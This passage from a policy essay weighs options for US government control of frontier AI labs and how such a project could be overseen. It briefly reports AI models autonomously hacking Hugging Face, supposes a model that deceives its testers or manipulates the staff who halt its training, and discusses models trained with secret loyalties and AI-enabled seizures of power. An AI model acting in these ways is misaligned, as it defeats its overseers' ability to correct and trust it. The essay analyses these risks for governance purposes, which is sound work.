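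Hegseth never carried out this threat. According to experts cited in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026), nobody had tested the DPA against a frontier model as of September 2026. Using it would also have contradicted the other threat, since the DPA would treat Anthropic as essential to national security while the designation treated it as a danger. Lin took the contradiction as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. But a threat can work without an order, and Rozenshtein notes that other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms by the time Hegseth made his threat.

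Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them. Congress has done so at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, which monitors federal spending, but it let them lapse for weeks in late 2025. They were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to 11 December, as part of a stopgap funding measure that became law at the start of September. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the measure passed both chambers by wide margins.

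A bill in the House would extend the DPA's powers for five years and narrow Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president could use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but no senator had introduced a companion bill by August. The limit may be weaker than it sounds, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves. Even so, a project that depended on the DPA would need Congress to keep renewing the act.

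### Shares and licences

The government could also become a part-owner of AI companies. On 5 June 2026 Trump said the United States might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had recently argued that the public should own 50 per cent of the large AI companies. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) cites reports that senior officials had held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing.

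In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly floating a smaller version, in which leading AI companies would each give 5 per cent of their equity to US sovereign funds. Moon (2026) relays this Financial Times report in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*.

Altman's proposal would give the government money but almost no control, because a 5 per cent shareholder can easily be outvoted. Sanders's 50 per cent stake would bring in far more money. If the shares carried votes, the government could also block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders, though it could not pass one alone. Shareholders do not choose training runs, so the government would also need board seats or a special veto to control them.

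Two deals from 2025 show that a government's financial stake in a company can be separate from its control over it. In August the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel and accepted no seat on the board. In June, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the government obtained a "golden share", which carries no stake in the profits but gives the president a veto over decisions such as moving production abroad. A golden share in a frontier lab could cover the release of a model, a sale of the company or where it stores its weights. This would give the government more control over an AGI project than Altman's 5 per cent would.

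Companies can give shares away, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay for any it took by force. Congress would have to provide the money, and the House's Defense Production Act bill would limit the use of the Act for equity investments. Owning shares could also compromise the government as a regulator, because an order to delay a dangerous model would reduce the value of the shares it holds.

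Under a licensing system, by contrast, the government would get no profits but could stop a company from training or releasing a model. Congress would have to require companies to get permission for models above some threshold, which no federal law does now. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would go part of the way by letting the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's sponsors pointed to an incident in which OpenAI models, acting autonomously, had hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it.

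A shutdown order or a refused licence would let the government stop a lab, but not make it build anything. Companies would probably contest the threshold in court, and some would argue that publishing a model is protected speech. The agency would also need people who understand frontier models well enough to judge them, and the labs can pay such people far more than a government can.

### A merger or outright ownership

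In Aschenbrenner's version, the leading labs "voluntarily" merge into one national effort. Their boards and shareholders would have to agree, even if the government pressured them, and Congress would have to appropriate the trillions of dollars he expects chips and power to require. Antitrust law is another obstacle, since it exists partly to stop major competitors from merging. Even if the Justice Department declined to sue, state governments and private parties could.

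The DPA lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements among competing companies, and companies that follow such an agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the section authorizing these agreements among the few that never expire. The Act also provides for a reserve of industry executives whom the government can call into service. These provisions would suit shared research or common security rules better than a full merger, but they could let the labs start working together before Congress passed a new law.

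The researchers could still refuse to take part. The US government can take over a data centre, but the Constitution's ban on involuntary servitude means it cannot simply order a civilian scientist to work. Aschenbrenner lists "reduced freedom to leave" among the restrictions the core team would live under. Many of the labs' researchers are also foreign citizens, who would have trouble getting security clearances.

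In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Aschenbrenner treats failures of lab governance as a reason for state control, but this episode also counts against his plan, because a government that took over a lab could face the same revolt.

He partly answers this in a footnote, where he expects AI to have automated most lab employees' work by the time superintelligence arrives. If so, resignations would matter much less by then. But he wants the project to start a couple of years earlier, when it would still depend on people who could resign.

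Outright ownership would require the most from Congress. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he could not do so without authority from Congress. The original DPA included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The government would also have to pay the owners. Anthropic's value in February 2026 was more than 12 times the $30.4 billion the Pentagon requested for all DPA activities for fiscal year 2027. The government would have to buy OpenAI and separate DeepMind from Google as well. Congress can spend on that scale in a crisis, as it did in 2020, but it has shown no sign of doing so to buy AI companies.

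### The arguments for control

Aschenbrenner's reasons for state control are the theft of model weights, the lack of a proper chain of command at private companies, and the danger of a commercial race. *America's Superintelligence Project*, based on a year-long investigation of how such a project might work, supports him on theft, judging that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. But a government could improve security without directing the research, either by guarding data centres and vetting staff under a contract or by making good security a condition of a licence.

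He worries about employees as well as chief executives in the chain of command. He says the labs have so few internal controls that an unvetted employee could go rogue unnoticed. He also thinks a private company with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government. A licensing agency could forbid the most dangerous models but not command them, and he thinks whoever commands a weapon this powerful should answer to elected officials.

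Aschenbrenner also argues that competition makes it hard for labs to pause for safety. A lab that finds a safety problem may want to "spend some of our lead" to fix it, but if it pauses alone, a less careful rival overtakes it. A merged project could pause without fearing domestic rivals. Strict licensing could do the same by holding every lab to one rule, but Aschenbrenner doubts that it would be fast enough. He imagines officials during an intelligence explosion who have ambiguous safety measurements and a report that China has stolen the weights, and who must decide within days whether to delay the next training run by three months. A regulator used to taking years to write a standard could not decide that quickly.

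His case for full control rather than milder routes depends mostly on how fast AI progresses. Contracts, licences and a golden share could do most of what he wants if going from AGI to superintelligence takes years, but if it takes months, there may be no time for rules, and somebody has to be in command. He admits he is "not confident" a government project would handle the job competently, and claims only that startups would handle it worse.

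Others want public ownership for reasons that have little to do with a race. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman, 2024), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, defines public AI as layers of the technology that the government owns and operates, such as cloud infrastructure, data and models, together with utility-style regulation of private companies. Schneier's *On the Need for an AI Public Option* asks whether a few American companies should have sole charge of the technology, given their record on ethics and political speech. In an essay carried by Portside, the entrepreneur Charles Jennings argues for nationalising "key parts of AI" to prevent runaway systems and secure a large dividend for the public. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for public ownership in Zeteo in October 2026.

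Aschenbrenner wants fewer developers, whereas the Vanderbilt approach, a public option, would add one. It would give the government its own models and experts, making it less dependent on companies for products and information. It would not stop spies from stealing private labs' model weights or slow the commercial race, and it might even speed that race up. But the government would not have to seize companies or force them to merge, and the labs' staff could still work where they liked. Companies could also still refuse the government's terms, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's, which it could not have done if the state had owned it outright.

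### The arguments against

Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning government ownership, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes. He argues that markets show which ideas work because many companies try and most fail. Several of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago, and officials choosing whom to support at the time would probably have missed them. He expects government ownership to bring licensing and review procedures that protect established companies, until AI becomes a regulated monopoly. He would rather use broad taxes and general regulations to deal with AI's risks and share its gains.

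He also predicts favouritism, and recent use of the DPA gives this some support. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes how administrations of both parties have used the Act to subsidise favoured industries under an ever wider definition of national defence. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that DPA money has gone to projects with Republican backing, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. These cases concern energy subsidies and offer little evidence about whether officials could run a lab. Lin's finding that the government punished Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government is more relevant, because it involves a frontier lab from which the government wanted something.

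Thierer's argument about discovery is strongest against the equity proposals, whose supporters mostly want a share of the gains and could get it through taxes. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who regards competition as part of the danger. He also expects rising costs to leave only two or three leading developers whatever the government does, and so few developers would discover little by competing.

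Sceptics can also point to history. Explosives, steel, aircraft and computers all transformed warfare, and American governments mostly bought them, paid for research and regulated their sale without owning the industries. The internet began as a military research network, but universities did much of the work, and companies later built most of what people use. AI has many civilian uses, so on this record it looks more like these technologies than like the atomic bomb, which looks like an exception.

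Defenders of a national project can reply that frontier AI, like nuclear weapons and unlike steel or aircraft, depends on a physical bottleneck that governments can control, namely advanced chips and very expensive data centres. But this supports controlling the chips more than it supports a national project, because a government that controlled who could assemble enough of them would have a good deal of power over AI without merging or owning any labs.

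The government also may not know enough to run an AGI project. Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, complains in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) that most papers on the government's role contain misunderstandings and ideas that are six months out of date, which is "an eternity in the AI industry". Buying a lab would bring its expertise into the government, at least until people began to leave. Building a public alternative from scratch would be harder. Aschenbrenner calls competence perhaps the most important open question about the project and says that hardly anyone has worked on it.

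### How far the United States has gone

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, is the closest thing to an official AI Manhattan Project. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models in one platform to speed up research in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The mission makes the government a large user of AI and a partner of the labs, but gives it no shares in the labs and no power over what they train.

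President Biden's 2023 executive order had already used the DPA on AI labs in a much milder way, requiring them to report on their training runs and safety tests. It gave officials no power to stop anything. Rozenshtein notes that Republicans called the order overreach at the time. Trump later rescinded it.

Hegseth's ultimatum of February 2026 was a real attempt to control how the military could use an existing model, but it left the development of new models to the company. The blacklist that followed gave the Pentagon a way to punish a lab, though using it meant losing the lab's services. Trump and Altman have talked about government stakes that would bring in revenue. Sanders's 50 per cent stake would bring in much more, but it would give the government control only if it came with voting rights or board seats. The July shutdown bill would give the government real control over dangerous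 systems if Congress passed it. In September Trump said that existing laws, including the DPA, already gave him enough power to rein in AI.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project by 2027 or 2028 assumed that frightening demonstrations of AI would come first, and these have come roughly on time. Anthropic did not immediately release its Mythos model to the public because it considered the model too powerful, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Some company heads now talk openly about a government takeover. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, Altman said in early 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", and the head of the defence software company Palantir warned that Silicon Valley was inviting nationalisation.

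The project has not appeared. The leading labs are still separate, competing companies, private investors still pay for most of the data centres, and no core team has moved to a secure site. The Pentagon and one of the leading labs have spent much of 2026 in court, whereas Aschenbrenner expected the government to bring the labs into the project by "suave orchestration".

His forecast has until the end of 2028 to come true. It will be hard to judge, because he allowed that the labs might relate to the Pentagon much as Boeing does. On a loose reading, a few large defence contracts would confirm the forecast, and some labs already have those. A much better test would be whether the government commands the training of the most powerful models, and none of the measures taken so far comes close to that.

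## Who could check a centralised project

Because Anthropic was a separate company, it could resist the Pentagon in 2026 by turning down a contract and suing the government, and staff at rival labs could support it publicly. Merging the labs into one secret government project would remove most of these means of resistance. The project's leaders would answer mainly to the few officials cleared to know what they were doing. The planners of 2024 wrote little about who else might restrain those leaders.

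### Oversight in the plans

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner gives Congress the largest role in checking the project. He expects Congress to be involved because the project will need trillions of dollars and "for checks-and-balances", and he would have the Senate confirm key officials. Senators could question those officials before they start the job, but would then depend on the project for information. Current law lets a president limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight members of Congress, about as many as knew of the atomic bomb in 1944.

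Courts appear only in his general case for trusting American institutions, and his chapter on the project gives the press no role. He mentions universities when listing governance proposals that he thinks make "a category error", such as a public cloud for academics. The project's researchers would undergo "extreme vetting" and constant monitoring. He intends this to stop anyone from passing the weights to China, and it might well do so. But it would also make it very hard for a researcher to tell a journalist or a member of Congress that the project was breaking the law, and he offers no protected way to report it.

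In Aschenbrenner's account, the government would keep military uses, and the public would get civilian products "once the initial peril has passed". He expects companies to sell these products in a competitive market, and thinks open-source models a couple of years behind the best ones would help spread the benefits. He does not explain who would decide when the peril had passed. The officials running the project would know most about the danger, but they would lose some of their authority by declaring it over.

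The USCC's recommendation does not name an overseer. Amodei's 2024 essay was mostly about the power of democracies over autocracies, and he discussed limits on democratic governments later.

The history of American surveillance suggests how courts and Congress might deal with a secret programme. From 2006 a court that meets in secret approved the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Its judges heard only from the government's lawyers. In February 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to another surveillance law because the journalists, lawyers and human rights groups behind it could not prove that the government had monitored them. That June Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave secret documents to reporters. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the phone-records programme had gone beyond what Congress allowed, and Congress ended it in that form.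 Public courts and most legislators could act only after Snowden had broken the law and newspapers had published what he took. The security that Aschenbrenner wants for an AGI project would be designed to prevent such a leak.

### How power could concentrate

Aschenbrenner's Burkean case for a state project relies on the institutions that already restrain the American government. He points out that the armed forces could already seize power, and that nobody tries to prevent this by giving private companies nuclear arsenals. This is persuasive as a comparison between a president and a chief executive today. A president faces elections, a legislature that controls spending, and judges he cannot dismiss, while some chief executives control their own boards.

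But these institutions have always had help from the many people a government needs to carry out its orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can delay, resign or talk to the press. Aschenbrenner relies on this when he mentions "generals refusing to follow illegal orders". Yet he also notes that a coup by a chief executive with superintelligence "wouldn't even require cooperation from AI lab employees", because AI would be doing most of their work. He doesn't apply this point to the state, where automation could also replace the officials and soldiers who might stop a president.

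The loss of outside checks could happen gradually, starting with the merger itself. By taking over the other labs' chips and researchers, a single project would also remove the outsiders best able to judge its work. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle very advanced AI, points out in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that rival developers have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Without them, an outside critic would struggle to tell whether the project's claims about its models were true.

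A single project could also keep its best models to itself. Companies that compete for customers have to sell something close to their best work, so outsiders learn roughly what AI can do. A project without competitors wouldn't face that pressure, and official secrecy would give it a reason to withhold even more. Legislators, judges and reporters might then have to check officials whose AI was much more capable than their own, without knowing how large the difference was.

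The danger grows as AI takes over government work. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines an automated drone army carrying out unlawful orders that trained human soldiers would be more likely to object to. He also describes surveillance systems that could work out the most intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available data. Police states have always needed many informers and analysts, but with such systems they would need far fewer.

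Forethought is also concerned about secret loyalties. An insider could train a model to appear to serve its users while secretly serving one person or group. If copies of the model worked throughout the government and the armed forces, they could all help the insider. Forethought thinks this would be easier to hide in a single project, because fewer independent experts could discover the secret training. A president would not need a secret loyalty, because a model that obeyed the chain of command would follow even the president's illegal orders unless its developers had trained it to refuse them.

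The later steps are still speculative, and Forethought's analysis gives no probability for a coup. Armed forces would also take longer to automate than a lab because drones and robots have to be manufactured, so soldiers could probably refuse orders for some time after AI had replaced most researchers. But Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to remake American forces within years, which would leave Congress and the courts little time to find a substitute for soldiers' ability to refuse.

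### One project or several

Forethought's analysis, which it calls a "rough research note", compares one Western project with several on competition, security and the concentration of power. A merger would end the commercial race among Western labs, but the benefit might be smaller than it appears, because teams inside one project could still compete and regulation could restrain separate labs. Competition can also make AI safer, since labs examine each other's models and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. A merger could ease or intensify the race with China, because pooling chips might lengthen the American lead or provoke China to pool its own.

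The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the intelligence agencies, but it would be a more valuable target, so spies might try harder and start earlier. Forethought thinks the government could protect several labs or require them to protect themselves. A very large project might be easier to penetrate than several smaller ones, because it would have more people and buildings to watch.

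Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power, though it doesn't know by how much, and its best guess is that this makes centralisation "probably net bad". A well-designed project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and the law could bar it from lobbying or buying media companies. But a government could reverse these policies, whereas a company facing competitors has to keep selling good products to survive. Forethought has seen no plan with strong enough checks, and asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

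Forethought acknowledges that its guess against centralising could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project could keep its weights safe, or regulators might fail to restrain several labs. China might also be unable to speed up, in which case merging the labs would buy time for safety work. The judgement also depends on how one weighs the risk of dictatorship against the risk of losing control of AI. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals at under 10 per cent, lower than many others do. A reader who thinks it is 50 per cent might accept a more dangerous concentration of power in return for a project that could stop development. Forethought's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

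Aschenbrenner would reply that keeping the labs separate leaves the same power with their chief executives, whom voters cannot remove. He expects only two or three leading developers in any case. This is a serious objection to Forethought's view, and some of Forethought's other work supports it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a very fast intelligence explosion in which the first project to build AGI determines what happens next. Others would regain power only if the project chose to give it back, for example by publishing its models. A private company could end up in this position as easily as a government. Several labs therefore restrain each other only while their capabilities stay fairly close.

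A company that pulled ahead would start without an army, a police force or the power to classify its mistakes, and it would face a government that had all of these. In a national project, the same people would control both the best AI and the means of coercion. Forethought expects any AGI project to work closely with the government, but a president can supervise one project much more closely than several, so merging them would leave fewer independent centres of power. Amodei doubts that anyone can safely entrust advanced AI entirely to either governments or companies, and cites the East India Company as a business that took on the character of a state.

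To stop one lab from getting too far ahead, Forethought suggests outside oversight and a duty to sell cheap access to models close to the best. The leading lab might also have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. A government could impose such rules more credibly on a company than on itself. But each sale of weights would give spies another place to steal them from, which would weaken the security that Aschenbrenner considers essential.

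Forethought also disputes that a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but if revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, the market could still support a second developer. Antitrust law discourages a monopoly, and a government worried about national security could use contracts instead of a merger.

The paper argues that the design of the project or projects matters more than their number. One compromise would limit a central project to the expensive initial training and to safety tests, and require it to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Another would leave the labs separate but require a central body's approval before any of them trained a much more capable model. In both cases, people outside the government would still have advanced AI and some idea of what the best systems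 could do.

### Safeguards inside a project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but proposes seven safety features in case the government does. Several are meant to ensure that the project's leaders hear bad news. Technical teams would report to them at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from an agreed list. Urgent warnings could travel through a version of CRITIC, a system for sending critical intelligence to the White House. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one.

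Any technical employee could halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop production. A designated colleague would carry out the halt, and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior staff. Employees who disagreed with a safety decision could appeal to an expert panel anonymously, through a representative.

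The people enforcing these rules would all work inside the project, so they could see what was happening, but they would depend on its leaders for their jobs and clearances. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that it is unclear whether current whistleblower law would protect them. The law for government contractors covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove before an AI system has done any harm. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

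A civilian board of technical experts would hold most of the power to refuse, with legal authority from Congress to approve or block larger training runs and the use of new models inside the project. At each major stage, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that it was safe to continue, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Board members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors on site. They would be chosen by a process modelled on that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members need Senate confirmation and include no more than three from one party. Unlike the proposed AGI board, the nuclear board can only make recommendations.

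This board could see inside the project, but its independence would depend partly on the president. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission perhaps the closest existing model, because its decisions bind the industry. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners. A president who wanted to continue a training run could try to dismiss members of an AGI board, and Congress or the courts would have to stop him.

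An inspector general, an official who audits a government body from within, would face the same problem. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the project, with staff who understand AI. Inspectors general can demand records, issue subpoenas and hear complaints from whistleblowers. The Pentagon's inspector general also reports findings to Congress twice a year, but the secretary of defense can block some of that office's investigations on national security grounds, as long as he gives Congress his reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

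The limits on what the board may decide leave a larger gap. Hastings-Woodhouse would restrict it as far as possible to technical safety and leave the strategic use of AI to others, so that the board does not become too powerful. A model that reliably obeyed the president could therefore pass a safety case even if he meant to use it against his opponents. The paper leaves the concentration of power outside its scope, except to recommend that an office, possibly in the defence department, prepare for a group inside the project trying to seize power. Stopping the group could require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. This plan could work against a few rogue researchers, but it would be much less useful if the officials who command the military led the coup.

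Oversight also takes time, and there may be little of it if AI speeds up research. Hastings-Woodhouse calculates that if automated researchers made development 30 times faster, people might need to do at least 30 times as much review to keep up. The project should therefore set a hard limit, approved by the board, on how much its models may speed up its own research. A single project has an advantage here because it can enforce one set of limits on everyone.

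Amodei approaches the problem from the outside, by restricting what a government may do with AI. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, lists "misuse for seizing power" among the main dangers, whether by a dictator or a rogue company. The June essay proposes specific laws. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human officers. A court or legal review panel might hold an "off switch", or developers might train the weapons to recognise legitimate authority, or both. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police, and stop agencies from buying Americans' data from private companies for mass analysis. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI as capable as the government's in that case.

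Congress would have to pass these laws, and courts would mostly enforce them. The off switch is the most promising, because a judge could use it even after AI had replaced the soldiers who might have refused. But the judge would first have to learn of an unlawful order and trust that the switch worked, which only engineers with access to the weapons could test. Violations of the ban on domestic use would be easier to detect, since people would notice armed drones in their streets, but by then a court order might have little effect. People rarely find out that an agency has bought their data, so enforcing the rule on data purchases would take auditors with access to the agencies' contracts.

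The right to equally capable AI is hard to reconcile with a secret project. A defendant's lawyer would need to know what the prosecution had used and then get something as good. This is feasible while companies sell models nearly as good as the best. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, with civilian uses on hold, the government would have to share its secret models with the people it was prosecuting or not use them in court.

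### Pressure from outside

The experience of the Manhattan Project's scientists shows how much secrecy can weaken dissent. In 1945 a group in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan, and the physicist Leo Szilard gathered signatures for a petition to President Truman that never reached him. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, a panel of four physicists advised the committee that considered the bomb's use, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. After Hiroshima made the bomb public, many of the same scientists lobbied Congress against a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy, and Congress put a civilian commission in charge instead.

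AI workers can still organise in public. In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, they urged their companies to keep refusing to let the military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight. They accused the government of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. When there are several labs, a government refused by one can go to the next, and the signers understood this weakness. TechRadar reported that OpenAI and Google were already negotiating over the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

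A larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers at the launch, all from companies building frontier models, and the total soon passed 1,200. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and stressed that it asks for preparations, not for a slowdown now.

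Amodei and other senior executives signed the appeal alongside staff, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The companies have a reason to want help from Washington, because none of them can risk slowing down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains. The signers share Aschenbrenner's worry about competition, but they ask the government for a way to slow every lab down and say nothing about merging them. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) quotes one signer, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who feared an international race in which "no nation will win". The piece also says that similar appeals had made no difference before.

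The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks talk of a race to AGI has distorted the whole debate. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that might solve everything seems to justify any expense or harm. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who played down the climate impact of data centres by arguing that AGI is more likely than people to solve climate change. The institute says the US government under both Biden and Trump has become the "chief enabler" of the race. It also blames people who warn of human extinction from AI, because their warnings make the technology sound all-powerful and reduce policy to a choice between speeding up and slowing down.

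Later results have weakened part of this case. AI Now cited a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 per cent thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Labs used difficult mathematics tests to show progress, and AI Now dismissed those tests as very narrow. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the possibility of AGI deserves to be taken much more seriously than AI Now took it.

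Its complaint about the debate applies even if AGI is near. Aschenbrenner presents a government project as something that will happen "whether we like it or not", which leaves citizens to decide only how well to run it. If enough officials believe him, the forecast could help bring the project about. He has a fair point that a government may have to act within days in a crisis. But Congress could debate now, in public, who should command such a project and what it may not do, without revealing how to train a model.

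Ordinary citizens have so far had more chance to comment on superintelligence itself than on who should control it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. Many people clearly care about the issue, but the signatories are not a representative sample. The petition also did not ask who should control the technology. Someone could support the prohibition and still want the government to own the labs, or oppose both. A useful poll on a national AGI project would ask separately about regulating the labs, owning them and merging them, and tell respondents how much of the work would be secret.

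## Winning a lead and spending it on safety

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both accept that a lab could build an AI it cannot control. They argue that a country well ahead of its rivals has time to slow down and fix a dangerous model, while a country in a close race may feel it has to keep going. Whether this works depends on how large the lead is and how long the safety work takes.

### Where a lead would come from

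Amodei's 2024 essay only outlined how the coalition would get ahead. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives more detail. Anthropic puts computing power first because most past gains in AI came from using more of it. A lab with more chips can also run more experiments, so it tends to find better training methods sooner. Anthropic expects this advantage to compound as AI models do more of the research.

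The chip industry is one reason the plan calls for a coalition. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips in the United States, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. If these countries act together, they can supply their own data centres first and keep the best equipment from China. Pooling chips inside one project, as Aschenbrenner proposes, would allow larger training jobs without increasing the coalition's total number of chips. Three labs with equal numbers of chips could together run a training job three times as large as any of them could alone.

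The coalition has less of an advantage in talent and electricity. Anthropic acknowledges that Chinese labs have world-class researchers and "abundant and cheap energy". IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to make sure that companies can build data centres in the United States. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned a House committee that without strong controls on chips, the data centres for the largest training runs could move overseas, as the manufacture of solar panels and batteries did (Clark, 2025).

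Clark also asked Congress to restrict the export of certain model weights. The restriction would stop a company from selling or sending them abroad, but the coalition would still have to keep spies out of its labs.

### What the time could buy

Anthropic argues that a close race makes everyone less careful, because labs feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, also thinks they take fewer precautions. It reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In a US government test that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

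A coalition might use part of its lead to make its models safer. Suppose it is nine months ahead of its only rival, meaning the rival needs nine months to build what the coalition has today. The coalition's engineers discover that their newest model deceives its testers, and they need six months to fix the way they train it. If the coalition stops improving its models for those six months and the rival continues at its usual speed, the coalition will still be three months ahead when the fix is done.

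Now suppose that spies steal the weights on the first day of the delay and cut the lead to two months. The coalition could stop the repair after two months, with a third of the work done. It could finish the repair, ending up four months behind, and let the rival go ahead with a copy of the flawed model. It could also tell the rival about the flaw and try to persuade it to wait. If the theft instead came after four months of repair, the lead would already be down to five months. Cutting it to two would leave the coalition just enough time to finish level with its rival.

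Chip controls would give the coalition more time for repairs. If a chip shortage halved the rival's speed, the rival would need four months to close a two-month gap.

The example assumes that the coalition knows how long its lead is and how long the repair will take, which it probably would not. It also assumes that the coalition wants to use its lead for safety. Amodei's 2024 plan also relied on the lead for "robust military superiority", and every month without progress would reduce that superiority. A government that had just gained a military advantage over China might not want to give up two-thirds of it because engineers were worried about a test result.

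### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models this trade-off between speed and safety mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

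A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by an amount Δ. The best team wins, but its safety level can be no higher than Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, for example, the leader cannot choose a safety level of 0.5, because the second team could then win by choosing a level just below 0.3. That would give the second team nearly a 30 per cent chance of success, whereas losing would be worth nothing to it. To prevent this, the leader has to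 cut its own safety level to 0.2. The second team could then draw level only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader therefore wins the race, but with an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

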